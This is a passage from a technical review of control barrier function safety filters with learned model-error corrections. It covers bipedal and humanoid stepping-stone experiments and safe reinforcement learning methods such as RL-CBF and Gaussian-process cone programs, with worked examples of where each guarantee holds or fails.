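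Barrier functions had already solved the foot-placement problem in simulation. A requirement on where the foot lands applies only at the end of a step, whereas a barrier has to hold at every instant. Ames and colleagues describe how to turn the landing requirement into a barrier by confining the swing foot, the one in the air, throughout the step, and they show the simulated biped DURUS walking over stones this way. Grandia, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Layered Safety for Legged Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, knew of no barrier-based stepping controller that had succeeded on hardware. They suspected that the CBF-QP failed because it considers only the present instant. Their controller enforces the barrier both in a slow planner that looks ahead and in a fast torque controller, and the four-legged robot ANYmal used it to trot over stepping stones. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues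 kept the plain CBF-QP and addressed the model error instead.

### Stones that shrink during the step

From Grandia and colleagues they took the idea of a foothold constraint that tightens as the foot swings. The filter confines the foot to a virtual stone, which is very wide at the start of the step and narrows to the real target by the end. With F the horizontal position of the swing foot, O the centre of the stone and R(τ) half the virtual stone's width, the two barriers are

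h₁ = R(τ) − (O − F) and h₂ = R(τ) + (O − F).

The barriers h₁ and h₂ are both zero or more exactly when the foot is within R of the stone's centre. For example, if R is 15 cm and the foot is 10 cm short of the centre, h₁ is 5 cm and h₂ is 25 cm. At the start of a step, R is large enough that the barriers hardly restrict the foot, which still has to swing forward from behind the robot. At the end (τ = 1), R is half the width of the specified stone, or 4 cm for an 8 cm stone.

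Both barriers depend only on joint angles, so their relative degree is 2, and the team uses the exponential extension

h_e = ḣ + α_e·h

and requires ḣ_e ≥ −α(h_e) for each barrier. The first derivative ḣ follows from the geometry of the limbs and the joint speeds, so errors in mass, inertia or friction don't affect it. They enter only through ḧ, and the learned correction goes there.

One inequality limits the foot's horizontal acceleration from below and the other from above, so they can conflict. Suppose that R shrinks on a fixed schedule in time and that α is linear. Adding the two inequalities then cancels the foot's position and leaves

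R̈ + (α + α_e)·Ṙ + α·α_e·R ≥ 0.

If the virtual stone shrinks too fast to meet this condition, no torque satisfies both barriers. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues assume that the quadratic program always has a solution, and they found no exceptions in simulation or on hardware. Their program also does not limit the torques.

### Learning the total error

Stable walking needs well-defined torque profiles, so a robot that walks well records nearly the same torques each time it passes through a given state. The m + 1 independent actions that would separate a from b are out of reach, since trying them could make the robot fall. The team's algorithm, Projected Disturbance Learning (PDL), therefore fits one function of the state for each barrier,

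δ(x) = b(x) + a(x)·k(x),

where k is the controller that produced the data. The filter adds the estimate δ̂(x) to the rate that the nominal model predicts and enforces the barrier condition on the sum. Because δ̂ does not multiply the action, the constraint stays linear, and the coefficient of the action is still the nominal model's. A bad fit can put the limit in the wrong place, but it can't reverse the predicted effect of a torque, as the wrong-sign fit did for the wall robot.

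PDL follows the same episode cycle as DaCBarF, with two changes. It fits its estimators only to data from the newest episode, rather than pooling all episodes as DaCBarF does, because older data describe the error under an older controller. It also uses each new filter at full strength immediately, without trust weights. The estimators are neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, trained to minimise mean absolute error so that outliers have less influence.

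When δ is learned as a whole, the estimate is always one controller out of date. It describes the error at the previous episode's torques, but the new filter sends different torques, which have a different error.

### When the corrections settle

Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues prove no convergence and leave the analysis to future work. A one-dimensional example, which is not from their paper, shows what convergence depends on. Suppose the model predicts that h changes at the rate u, while the true rate is (1 + a)u + b. The previous episode used the action u_{j−1}, so a perfect fit gives δ̂ = b + a·u_{j−1}. If the constraint is active, meaning that the filter holds the action exactly at the limit, then u_j + δ̂ = −αh, or

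u_j = −αh − b − a·u_{j−1}.

The correct action u\* satisfies (1 + a)u\* + b = −αh, and subtracting it from both sides gives

u_j − u\* = −a·(u_{j−1} − u\*).

Each episode multiplies the error by −a, so the actions converge only if |a| is below 1, which means that the action's real effect must have the predicted sign and be less than twice as strong as predicted. The constant error b does not affect convergence because it is the same under every controller.

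Take b = 0 and αh = 1 m/s, so that h may fall at 1 m/s and no faster. The true rates of change of h, in m/s, are then:

| Real effect of the action | a | Before learning | After 1 episode | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the prediction | −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.88 | −0.94 |
| 1.5 times the prediction | 0.5 | −1.50 | −0.75 | −1.13 | −0.94 |
| 2.5 times the prediction | 1.5 | −2.50 | +1.25 | −4.38 | +4.06 |

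With a = −0.5 the filter starts out too cautious and approaches the limit from the safe side. With a = 0.5 the system is safe after one episode, breaks the condition again after two, is safe after three, and keeps alternating, so one good run doesn't show that the next will be safe. With a = 1.5 the corrections grow without bound, although every fit is perfect. Blending would help in this case, because executing the average of the previous action and the new one would change the factor from −1.5 to −0.25.

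On a real robot, a varies with the state, and each new filter takes the robot through slightly different states, so even |a| < 1 everywhere would not be a proof.

### What happened in simulation and on the robot

In simulation, the team multiplied the rotational inertia of every limb by ten but left the masses and the filter's model unchanged. The stones were 4 cm wide. With the nominal model, the largest violation at foot placement was 2.0 cm, and the robot missed the stone and fell. After three episodes of PDL, the largest violation was 0.3 cm. The learned filter still broke its constraint slightly, since the foot was at worst 2.3 cm from the centre of the stone, just past its edge.

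The team also tried a constant margin large enough for the worst error, again in simulation. It kept the foot within the barriers, but the robot struck the ground hard and bent its torso too far. If both barriers are at a constant value and α is linear, a margin δ̄ narrows the virtual stone by δ̄/(α·α_e) on each side, even when the actual error at that moment is small or helpful.

On the hardware, model error arose naturally, mainly from considerable joint friction and imperfect measurements of mass and inertia. An external computer solved the quadratic program 1,000 times a second. For specified stones of 8 cm, the largest violation of the barriers fell from 9.2 cm to 1.9 cm in two episodes, and the robot crossed the stones. If the violation shrank by a constant factor per episode, it roughly halved each time in both settings. But the team reports only one sequence of episodes in each, and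 no success rate over repeated crossings.

Because some error remained, the physical stones were 10 cm wide, 1 cm wider on each side than the filter assumed. Making the filter aim for a smaller target than the real one is the same remedy as drawing the line h = 0 in front of the wall. The added margin is smaller than the largest remaining violation, however. If a violation of 1.9 cm occurred at touchdown, the foot would miss the stone by 9 mm, and a stone would have to be almost 12 cm wide to cover that violation on both sides. But 1.9 cm is the maximum violation of the barriers on hardware, and the barriers also apply in mid-swing, when a violation does no harm as long as the foot recovers before it lands.

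The guarantee behind the experiment is projection-to-state safety. If the remaining error |δ − δ̂| never exceeds δ̄ and α is linear, the foot stays within a virtual stone widened by δ̄/(α·α_e) on each side. The guarantee also requires the quadratic program to have a solution at every instant and the state to be inside the barriers' safe set after each foot strike, when the impact abruptly changes the joint speeds. As in the Segway tests, the team observed the smaller violations and the crossing in particular runs and did not establish a δ̄ for future ones. The barriers also do not cover balance, so a robot can place its foot correctly and then fall.

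### Reinforcement learning as the source of the correction

A simulated robot can fall as often as necessary, so it can supply the varied data that AMBER-3M could not. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Choi, Castañeda and colleagues, 2020) used simulation to learn separate a and b terms for RABBIT, another planar robot with five links and four motors. The quadratic program has five constraints that depend on the model: two barriers on foot position, two limits on the contact force, and a Lyapunov condition that keeps the robot close to its gait but can be relaxed when it conflicts with safety. Each constraint needs four numbers for a and one for b, so the network outputs 25 numbers at every state.

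Reinforcement learning has an unusual role in this design because the quadratic program still chooses the torques, not the network. The network's reward is highest when the corrected rates match the measured ones, and failure incurs an extra penalty. Random noise on the actions provides the variety needed to tell a from b. Supervised learning could optimize nearly the same objective, as it did in the Segway experiments. Choi and colleagues prefer reinforcement learning because one process covers all five constraints and the robot explores more of the relevant states as its filter improves, but they call the choice between the two an open question.

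In the main test, the robot's masses and inertias were all twice the model's values, and the stones were 5 cm wide and randomly spaced. After 133 training episodes of ten steps each, or about 75 minutes of computation, the robot landed on all 20 stones in the plotted run and stayed within the friction limit. With the nominal filter, it missed a stone after 5.6 steps on average over ten runs. The learned correction also worked when an otherwise unmodified 32 kg robot carried 43 to 72 kg on its torso, a load not used in training. This range presumably has a lower limit because a correction learned on a robot of twice the mass is too strong for one near its original weight.

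The method failed when the robot was much lighter than its model. With all masses and inertias at 0.7 times the model's values, the nominal controller fell after one step, but training still produced a safe walk. At half the model's values, the nominal controller failed after 0.06 seconds and training made no progress. Scaling every mass and inertia by a factor s leaves the effect of gravity on the motion unchanged and multiplies the effect of each torque by 1/s, so a = 1/s − 1 in the one-dimensional example. Doubling the masses gives a = −0.5, and halving them gives a = 1, the value at which PDL's corrections would oscillate forever. A robot much lighter than its model is therefore hard for both methods, though for different reasons.

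Choi and colleagues also can't guarantee that their quadratic program has a solution, although it had one far more often after training than with the nominal model.

### Walking as staying inside a set

The filter in the AMBER-3M study needed a reference gait to adjust, but *Neural Gaits* (Jimenez Rodriguez, Csomay-Shanklin et al., 2022) used none on the same robot. It describes walking as forward invariance, with five conditions that the robot has to keep meeting. For example, the torso has to stay between about 18 degrees to one side of vertical and 3 degrees to the other, and the swing foot has to clear the ground. Other conditions concern impact, such as whether the robot's posture after a foot strike mirrors the one before.

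The policy is a neural network that sets the desired joint angles. It takes only two numbers as input, which describe the motion about the unpowered contact with the ground. If the motors track the desired angles perfectly, these two numbers determine the whole state, and their dynamics are called the zero dynamics. Training minimises a barrier loss, the total amount by which the barrier conditions fail,

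max(0, −ḣ − α(h)),

averaged over sampled states in the region where each condition has to hold. The team proves that the loss is zero if and only if the zero dynamics satisfy every barrier condition throughout these regions. A second theorem extends safety to the full robot if the joint errors decay fast enough, but it does not cover foot impacts. The trained network's loss was also about 0.005, so the premise of the first theorem held only approximately.

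The method accounts for model error by learning a correction to the zero dynamics instead of a separate δ for each barrier. This correction has only two components and remains valid if the designer changes a barrier. With the first policy, the robot walked in simulation but stumbled in the real world. After one round of data collection and retraining, the real robot walked unaided, though not reliably at different speeds. After a second round, it could walk at a range of speeds. The task did not include stepping stones, and the team does not report the number of falls.

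### Filtering the command to a humanoid

A humanoid has many more joints than AMBER-3M, and its walking policy is often a neural network for which nobody has a usable model. In *SHIELD*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) place the filter above such a policy, where it changes the commanded walking velocity and leaves the joint torques to the network. In SHIELD's nominal model, which is as simple as the wall robot's, the body moves at exactly the commanded velocity, and any deviation caused by the legs counts as a disturbance. *CBF-RL* (2025) instead uses the barrier while training a humanoid's policy.

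That disturbance is partly random, so the team learns a distribution instead of a single value. They train a conditional variational autoencoder on about six minutes of walking data. This neural network uses the last four positions and commands to generate plausible samples of the error. The mean of the samples corrects the command so that the robot tracks it better, and their spread determines how cautious the filter has to be. The network takes the unfiltered command as input to avoid a circular calculation, but this leaves a gap like PDL's, because the robot executes the filtered command instead.

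With random errors, the filter enforces the discrete barrier condition on average,

E[h(x_{k+1})] ≥ α·h(x_k), with 0 < α < 1.

This does not rule out a collision, but it limits the probability of one. Let σ² bound the variance of h from one step to the next, and let s be the most by which h can fall short of its expected value in a single step. The probability of leaving the safe set within K steps is then at most

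e^(y/s)·(σ²K/λ)^(λ/s²), where y = α^K·h(x₀) and λ = y·s + σ²K.

For s = 0.1 and σ²K = 0.01, the bound is 0.3% when y = 0.5 and 15% when y = 0.25, so it depends strongly on the starting clearance. In practice, the user picks an acceptable risk and the program computes the α that achieves it.

The bound depends on correct values of σ and s. Yang and colleagues take σ from the largest value in their data and s from the longest footstep, so a surface that the robot has never walked on could invalidate both. The proof covers only one obstacle at a time. The bound also grows with the length of the walk, because it is the sum of the bounds for successive horizons of K steps. In their simulations, a horizon was ten steps of 10 ms, so at a risk of 1% per horizon the summed bound reaches 100% after ten seconds and is no longer informative. The simulated robot violated the constraint far less often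 than the bound allowed.

On hardware, the filter ran on a Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.32 m tall, with two walking controllers and onboard sensors. An ordinary discrete barrier filter either hit the obstacle or, with more cautious settings, took almost twice as long to reach the goal. SHIELD avoided the obstacle, and outdoors it kept the robot clear of pedestrians. The team does not report how many trials it ran. SHIELD's safety constraint applies to the position of the body on the ground, which tolerates errors of several centimetres, so the result does not extend to foot placement.

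A margin can also replace the learned error on a humanoid. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) filter the desired joint velocities with a conservatively tuned ISSf barrier. A second controller then finds torques that satisfy the full dynamics and keep the feet from slipping. They tested this in simulation and on a real robot during walking, remote operation and balancing on one leg.

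### Predicting the next step

The choice of foothold affects the robot for the whole of the next step, so a filter can act once per step on the planned foothold. Paredes and Hereid (2026), in *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction*, do this for the humanoid Digit in simulation. Their model treats the robot as an inverted pendulum of constant height H. If the foot lands at a distance u from the centre of mass, the position of the centre of mass relative to that foot at the end of the next step is

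p = A·L − cosh(T·√(g/H))·u,

where L is the angular momentum about the contact point, T the step duration and A a constant. With steps of 0.35 s and a centre of mass at 0.9 m, say, the factor in front of u is about 1.7. Moving the foothold by 1 cm therefore shifts the body by 1.7 cm one step later.

The filter applies three kinds of barrier to the predicted state. The feet must land at least 8 cm apart sideways, the body must not lean too far from the supporting foot, and the pendulum's energy must stay within limits. If the sideways energy is positive, the body can swing all the way over the supporting foot, and the robot then has to cross its legs to avoid a fall. A wider step lowers this energy. In each direction, the safe footholds form at most two intervals, so the filter only has to move the proposed foothold to the nearest safe point and needs no quadratic-program solver.

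Paredes and Hereid also used the barrier during training, as a penalty on footholds whose predicted outcome breaks the condition. They then pushed the simulated robot every three seconds and added up the depth of all violations of the 8 cm rule, scaled so that the worst policy scores 1:

| Policy | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the penalty | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Trained with the penalty | 0.13 | 0 |

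The filter alone did not remove the violations because the low-level controller does not place the foot exactly where the filter specifies. A policy trained with the penalty steps wider from the outset, which leaves room for such errors. But with both the filter and the penalty, the robot swayed more and took longer to settle at the commanded velocity. The scores come from a single trial on flat ground with a fixed step duration. The guarantee applies to the pendulum model, not to Digit, and the method has not yet been tested on the physical robot.

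### Stepping stones without a barrier filter

Recent humanoids cross stepping stones with learned policies and no barrier filter. *Walk the PLANC* (Dai, Compton and colleagues, 2026) describes one such project, which included two members of the AMBER-3M team. A pendulum model plans each footstep during training, and the policy's reward includes a Lyapunov function that measures how closely the robot follows the plan. In 4,096 simulated environments, the policy crossed the hardest flat stones every time, compared with 56% of the time for reinforcement learning without the plan. On the hardest stones of varying height, the policy succeeded 97% of the time and the baseline never did, but the baseline had trained only on flat stones.

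The policy also crossed stones on a real G1, with a terrain map prepared in advance and a motion-capture system to locate the robot. Dai and colleagues give no success rate for the hardware. *BeamDojo* (2025) reports an 80% success rate for its transfer from simulation to a real G1 on stones and beams. In *MARCH* (2026), the experimenters kept trying until the robot had crossed a row of four stones once, and they explicitly claim no success rate.

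## Keeping a reinforcement learner safe while it explores

The stepping-stone policies were trained in simulation, where a fall does no damage. A policy that learns on the real machine has to act safely during training too.

Keeping a learner safe while it explores is harder than keeping a finished policy safe. Engineers can test a finished policy and fit the filter's model to data from the states it visits. A learner changes with every update, so tests of the previous version may not apply to the current one. It has to try unfamiliar actions to find out which are good, and its early policies are the worst, when the filter's model has the least data behind it. *Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022), the longer journal version of the paper on the online learning method described earlier, describes the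 dilemma that running the system safely requires data that can only be collected by running it.

The filter therefore has to start from some model, however poor, and allow for the model's errors while the data come in.

### How RL-CBF corrects each action

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, built such a filter around existing reinforcement learning algorithms and called the result RL-CBF. It describes the system in time steps:

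x_{k+1} = f(x_k) + g(x_k)u_k + d(x_k).

Here f and g form the nominal model, and d is everything the model leaves out. After each step, the algorithm subtracts the nominal prediction from the observed state, which gives a noisy measurement of d at x_k.

A Gaussian process turns these measurements into a prediction for every state, with a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The standard deviation is small near measured states and grows with distance from them. The filter then assumes that d lies within an error band,

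μ(x) − cσ(x) ≤ d(x) ≤ μ(x) + cσ(x).

With c = 2, this holds at a given state with about 95% probability. The computation needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so Cheng and colleagues refit it between episodes using only the latest 1,000 or so.

At each step, a quadratic program looks for the smallest correction Δu to the policy's proposal u_RL:

minimise ‖Δu‖ + Kε
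subject to h_worst(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − η)·h(x_k) − ε,

together with the limits on the action. This is the discrete-time barrier condition, with η as the fraction of h that the system may lose in one step, and with slack ε. The penalty K is enormous, for example 10¹², so the program uses slack only when no available action satisfies the condition. The barrier has to be affine, h(x) = pᵀx + q, and the worst next value within the error band is then

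h_worst(x_{k+1}) = pᵀ[f + g(u_RL + Δu) + μ] + q − c|p|ᵀσ.

Suppose the wall robot moves in steps of 0.1 s with η = 0.2. At 0.5 m from the wall, it must be at least 0.4 m away after the next step. The Gaussian process estimates that the robot slips 5 mm towards the wall per step, with a standard deviation of 5 mm. The filter allows for a slip of 15 mm and limits the speed to 0.85 m/s, instead of the 1 m/s the nominal model would allow. Once more data have reduced the standard deviation to 1 mm, the limit rises to 0.93 m/s.

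### Adding past corrections to the policy

In the simpler of two architectures, the robot executes the policy's proposed action plus the filter's correction. The learning algorithm then updates the policy around the proposed action, which the robot never took. If the policy proposed 3 m/s and the filter allowed 1 m/s, the next version of the policy still starts from 3 m/s.

The second architecture adds the corrections from all earlier policy iterations to the proposal. In iteration i, the executed action is

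u_i = u_RL,i + (u_CBF,0 + … + u_CBF,i−1) + u_CBF,i.

The next proposal includes the first iteration's correction of −2 m/s, so it starts from 1 m/s, and only the last term is a new correction. Computing the sum exactly would require storing every earlier policy and solving a quadratic program for each, so Cheng and colleagues train a second neural network to approximate it. The last quadratic program still corrects the total, so errors in this network do not weaken the safety argument. However, because of these errors, a separate theorem that limits how much reward one update can lose no longer applies.

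### The lemma

Cheng and colleagues prove that if the quadratic program has a solution with ε = 0 at every state in the safe set, the safe set is forward invariant with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that d lies outside the error band. If the program sometimes needs slack, but never more than ε in the enlarged set h ≥ −ε/η, then the enlarged set is forward invariant with the same probability.

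The proof of the second case takes one line. Inside the error band, the constraint ensures that h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − η)h(x_k) − ε. Adding ε/η to both sides gives

h(x_{k+1}) + ε/η ≥ (1 − η)·[h(x_k) + ε/η],

so h + ε/η can never turn negative if it starts at zero or above. With η = 0.2, a slack of up to 1 cm per step costs at most 5 cm.

The slack has to stay below ε throughout the enlarged set, not only in the original one, which is a strong requirement. The car whose barrier was designed for brakes of 5 m/s², but whose brakes deliver only 4 m/s², fails to meet it. When the car reaches h = 0 at 10 m/s, full braking leaves a shortfall of 2 m/s in ḣ. The car then continues to h = −2 m, where it hits the obstacle, although the continuous-time version of the lemma, applied to that shortfall with α at 2 per second, would suggest that h stays above −2/2 = −1 m. The bound fails because the barrier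 condition requires h to increase once it is negative, and by h = −1 m the shortfall has grown to about 3.5 m/s. Slack keeps the quadratic program solvable, but the violation is bounded only if the brakes can stop h from falling somewhere outside the safe set. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they take a valid safe set as given.

### From one state to a whole run

The error band holds with 95% probability at a single state, but forward invariance concerns every state the system visits. If the errors at successive steps were independent, the probability that the band holds throughout a 100-step run would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The lemma's proof relies on the band at every step but keeps the 95% probability, which applies to only one step.

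The share of runs that end in a crash can be lower than 99.4%, because only errors towards the unsafe side matter, and only when the filter has already brought the system to its limit. One bad step reduces h, which is harmless if h is large. Errors at neighbouring states are also similar, so 100 steps contain far fewer than 100 independent chances to fail. But if the band is wrong in some region, it is wrong on every visit until new data correct it.

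A wider band would solve much of this problem if the errors really followed the Gaussian process. With c = 5, the chance that the band holds for 20,000 independent steps, or 100 episodes of 200 steps, is about 99%. However, the wall robot's speed limit would then be 0.70 m/s instead of 0.85 m/s while the standard deviation is 5 mm. The probabilities also depend on the kernel, the function with which the engineer specifies how similar d is at nearby states. If the real error changes more abruptly than the kernel allows, the band is too narrow and none of these figures apply. In the first episode there are no measurements, so the kernel alone sets the width of the band.

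RL-CBF uses only affine barriers, which keeps the discrete-time condition linear in the action but limits the safe sets it can handle. Several affine barriers together define a region with flat sides and no holes. Such a region can represent a limit on an angle or a minimum gap between cars, but not the space around a pillar.

### What the RL-CBF experiments tested

Cheng and colleagues combined RL-CBF with two standard learning algorithms, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), and ran each with and without the filter in two simulated tasks.

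In the first task, the policy had to balance a pendulum while keeping it within 1 radian of upright. Both filtered learners stayed inside this limit throughout training and quickly came close to the best possible reward. The unfiltered learners violated the limit severely, and they found an equally good policy more slowly and only sometimes. The first filtered policy was poor, and the filter intervened only enough to keep the pendulum safe, so it rested at the edge of the safe region. By the end of training, the policy swung the pendulum upright without any intervention from the filter.

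The test did not meet the assumptions of the lemma, because the model error depended on the action, whereas d(x) depends only on the state. The filter's model overestimated both the mass m and the length l by 40%. A torque accelerates the pendulum in proportion to 1/(ml²), so each torque had 1.4³ ≈ 2.7 times the predicted effect. This error helps when the filter pushes the pendulum back towards upright, because the push is stronger than planned, but it is dangerous when the filter lets through part of an outward torque. The motor could also produce more than three times the torque needed to hold the pendulum at the edge of the safe region, which made the task easier.

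The second task was a chain of five cars. The policy controlled the fourth car and had to save fuel while the filter kept the car at least 2 m from its neighbours. The filter's model left out the car's own drag and was inaccurate about how the other drivers accelerate and brake. Neither filtered learner broke the 2 m limit during training, while almost all trials of the unfiltered learners had collisions, even late in training. With the filter, TRPO learned faster and reached a higher reward. DDPG never found a good policy with or without the filter, but the filtered version stayed safe, which supports the claim that safety does not depend on how well the policy learns.

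Cheng and colleagues' simulation also departed from the theory by adding random noise to every car's acceleration, although the lemma assumes deterministic dynamics. More data narrows the error band around the average behaviour but does not reduce the noise in each step. The cars could accelerate or brake at up to 100 m/s², ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the filter almost always had a strong enough action available. With realistic braking limits, it would have needed slack far more often.

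The comparison of learning speed also favours RL-CBF because the filtered learners had a nominal model and the baselines didn't. The experiments show that a rough model is worth having, but they don't separate its contribution from the barrier's.

### Robust barriers with a learned disturbance set

Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, removed the restriction to affine barriers by returning to continuous time. There the barrier condition involves only the gradient of h and stays linear in the action even if the obstacle is round. Their system is

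ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x), with d(x) somewhere in a set D(x).

If D(x) is the convex hull of finitely many corner points ψ₁, …, ψ_p, then the worst disturbance for h is always at a corner, because ḣ is linear in d. The filter therefore enforces

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)) − min over i of ∇h(x)·ψ_i(x).

A function h is a robust control barrier function if a continuous controller can satisfy this condition everywhere. The method's theorem guarantees that the safe set is forward invariant for every disturbance that stays within D. Unlike the lemma in RL-CBF, this guarantee is not probabilistic.

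The guarantee becomes probabilistic again when the algorithm learns D. Emam and colleagues fit one Gaussian process to each state variable and let D(x) be the box of two standard deviations around the predicted means. At a given state, each variable's interval contains the true value with a probability of about 95.5%. With three state variables and independent errors, the probability that all three intervals do so falls to about 87%. These probabilities apply to a single state, not a whole run. The unknown part of the dynamics still depends only on the state. The filter also includes slack, which the theorem does not account for, and it must run often enough to keep the system safe between updates.

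Both tests were simulations that satisfied the state-only assumption by design. In the first, a wheeled robot drove to a goal among round obstacles, with a disturbance that imitated a slope and depended only on the robot's heading. The second again used a chain of five cars, with a model that was wrong about the other cars but exact for the one the policy controlled. Emam and colleagues observed no violations in either test. Every learner they compared, including the baselines, had the robust filter, so the experiments don't measure how many violations it prevented.

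The methods differed in how fast they learned. The new method lets the learning algorithm account for the filter's corrections, and one version also trains on short simulated runs of the partly learned model. Averaged over ten training runs, the version with simulated runs learned fastest on the wheeled robot, while the version without them was only slightly faster than the baselines. With the cars, both versions learned much faster than the baselines.

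*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes later filters that replace the Gaussian process with a disturbance observer, which estimates the disturbance acting on the system while it runs.

### When the uncertainty grows with the action

A wrong mass or a weak motor makes the error depend on the action, as the pendulum showed. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, therefore learn the projected disturbance in the form b(x) + a(x)·u. They give b and each component of a its own kernel and combine them so that a single Gaussian process can learn from measurements of the total. Its mean prediction is linear in u, and its standard deviation is the length of a vector that is linear in u. With L̂_f h and L̂_g h as the corrected estimates of the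 Lie derivatives, the barrier condition becomes

L̂_f h(x) + L̂_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ β·‖G(x)[1; u]‖,

where the matrix G comes from the data and β sets the width of the error band.

A constraint that bounds the length of a vector by a linear expression is a second-order cone constraint, so the filter is now a second-order cone program instead of a quadratic program. It is still convex and fast to solve. On a laptop, one step took 7.4 ms on average.

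This program can have no solution even when the action has no limits. Suppose the wall robot backs away from the wall, and the model predicts that each 1 m/s of speed raises ḣ by 1 m/s. If the error band grows by 0.5 m/s for each 1 m/s of speed, the guaranteed gain is 0.5 m/s, and a high enough speed satisfies the condition. If the band grows by 1.2 m/s, each additional 1 m/s of speed lowers the guaranteed value of ḣ by 0.2 m/s, so backing away faster cannot help. The program then has a solution only if moving slowly or staying still is safe enough.

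With several action components, the test uses the sign of the smallest eigenvalue λ of the matrix β²Σ − (L̂_g h)ᵀ(L̂_g h), where Σ describes how the uncertainty grows in each direction of the action space. If λ is negative, the predicted effect on h grows faster than the uncertainty in some direction, and a large enough action in that direction is certain to satisfy the constraint. Castañeda and colleagues also derive the exact conditions for the other cases.

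Their error band addresses the weakness in the RL-CBF lemma. With probability at least 1 − δ, it holds simultaneously for all states and actions in a bounded region and for any number of measurements. The theorem requires bounded measurement noise and an error function that fits the kernel, with a known limit on a norm that measures how complicated the function is. The price is the size of β,

β² = 2B² + 300·κ·ln³((N + 1)/δ),

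where B is the limit on the norm, N the number of measurements, and κ the most information that N + 1 measurements could provide about the function. For 189 measurements, δ = 5% and κ = 20, β is about 1,800, against a multiplier of 2 in RL-CBF. A band of 1,800 standard deviations would leave most filters without a permitted action. A working filter will usually need a smaller multiplier, and then the theorem no longer supplies the 95%.

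The 2021 test simulated cruise control on a car with twice the assumed mass and rolling resistance. The car tried to reach 24 m/s behind a vehicle travelling at 14 m/s while keeping a distance of at least 1.8 seconds times its own speed. The nominal filter violated this constraint after about seven seconds. Castañeda and colleagues collected data over seven episodes, stopping each one when the program had no solution or the car became unsafe. With the final 189 measurements, the car stayed safe and drove almost as well as with a perfect model. But the first episode ran the nominal filter until it violated the constraint, so the training was not safe.

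### Testing the brakes before they are needed

The cruise control example shows how a safe action can become unavailable. While the road is clear, the car mostly accelerates, so it collects little data on braking. When it approaches the vehicle ahead, it needs to brake, but braking is the action with the largest uncertainty.

The 2022 algorithm prevents this by monitoring λ. While λ stays below a threshold just under zero, the cone program filters the nominal action as usual. When λ reaches the threshold, the algorithm applies an action in the best-understood safe direction, measures the response and adds it to the data. This reduces the uncertainty in that direction and lowers λ again. The program is then recursively feasible, meaning it continues to have a solution for as long as the system runs.

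The safety guarantee of Castañeda and colleagues holds over the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. Besides the error band and a valid barrier, the proof assumes that:

- λ is negative at the start, so a safe direction is known from the model or from a few measurements;
- the barrier has relative degree 1, and the learned estimate of L_g h never becomes zero;
- a new measurement never cancels the safe direction that prompted it;
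- the nominal policy varies smoothly with the state.

The proof also assumes that actions can be as large as necessary. A negative λ shows that a strong enough push in the safe direction will work, but the brakes may not be strong enough to provide it. A reinforcement learner that draws its actions at random does not strictly meet the smoothness condition. Both tests used hand-designed controllers instead of learners.

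In the cruise-control simulation without earlier data, the car occasionally braked briefly as a deliberate test, and it stayed safe. Without these tests, and with measurements taken only at regular intervals, the optimization program no longer had a solution and the car became unsafe. With a good set of earlier data, the car didn't need the brake tests, which removed the discomfort they caused.

The second simulation used a vehicle, controlled by acceleration and turning rate, that drove between targets around a circular obstacle. It moved twice as fast as the nominal model predicted and turned 1.5 times as fast, so its tightest turn was a third wider than predicted. The vehicle left the safe set under the nominal filter but stayed inside under the learning filter. *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes (2024)* has since extended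 the cone program and its feasibility conditions to barriers with a higher relative degree, but without this strategy for collecting data, a solution is still not guaranteed to exist at the next step.

### Exploring only when the filter is stuck

*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for a known safe direction at the start. The nominal model can be zero everywhere, as if nothing were known about the dynamics. The filter looks for an action that is safe even in the worst case, the lower end of the error band for ḣ. When the filter is about to run out of such actions, the algorithm uses the upper end of the band instead and applies the action that could raise h the most.

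This optimism comes from bandit algorithms, which search for the best of many options with unknown payoffs. If the chosen action works as well as estimated, h rises. Otherwise, the measurement lowers the estimate for that action, and the algorithm tries another. Eventually the cautious filter has enough data to find a solution again.

The system may drift towards the boundary during this search, so the method needs a safety margin. Capone and colleagues assume that at every state some available action achieves ḣ ≥ −α(h) + r, with a known reserve r > 0. They also assume that the system starts where α(h) ≥ r, and that there are known limits on how fast the state can change and on the complexity of the dynamics. Unlike the 2022 proof, theirs includes limits on the action. If the algorithm samples fast enough, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the system stays safe and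 that the algorithm stops exploring after a finite number of measurements N_max.

The theorem as printed gives a lower limit on the time between samples, but the argument needs an upper limit, because all N_max measurements have to fit into the time before the system could reach the boundary. An earlier version of the work, *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023), also requires a high sampling frequency.

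If the wall robot has a top speed of 1 m/s, α is 2 per second and r is 0.2 m/s, the robot has to start at least 10 cm from the wall, a distance it would cover in 0.1 s at top speed. With moderate values for the other constants (β = 2, a noise level of 0.1 and an information gain of 10), the formula for N_max gives about 6,900 measurements. To fit them into 0.1 s, the robot would have to take one every 14 microseconds. The bound is a worst case and real runs may need far fewer measurements, but a robot that samples 1,000 times a second would be far too slow for the guarantee to apply.

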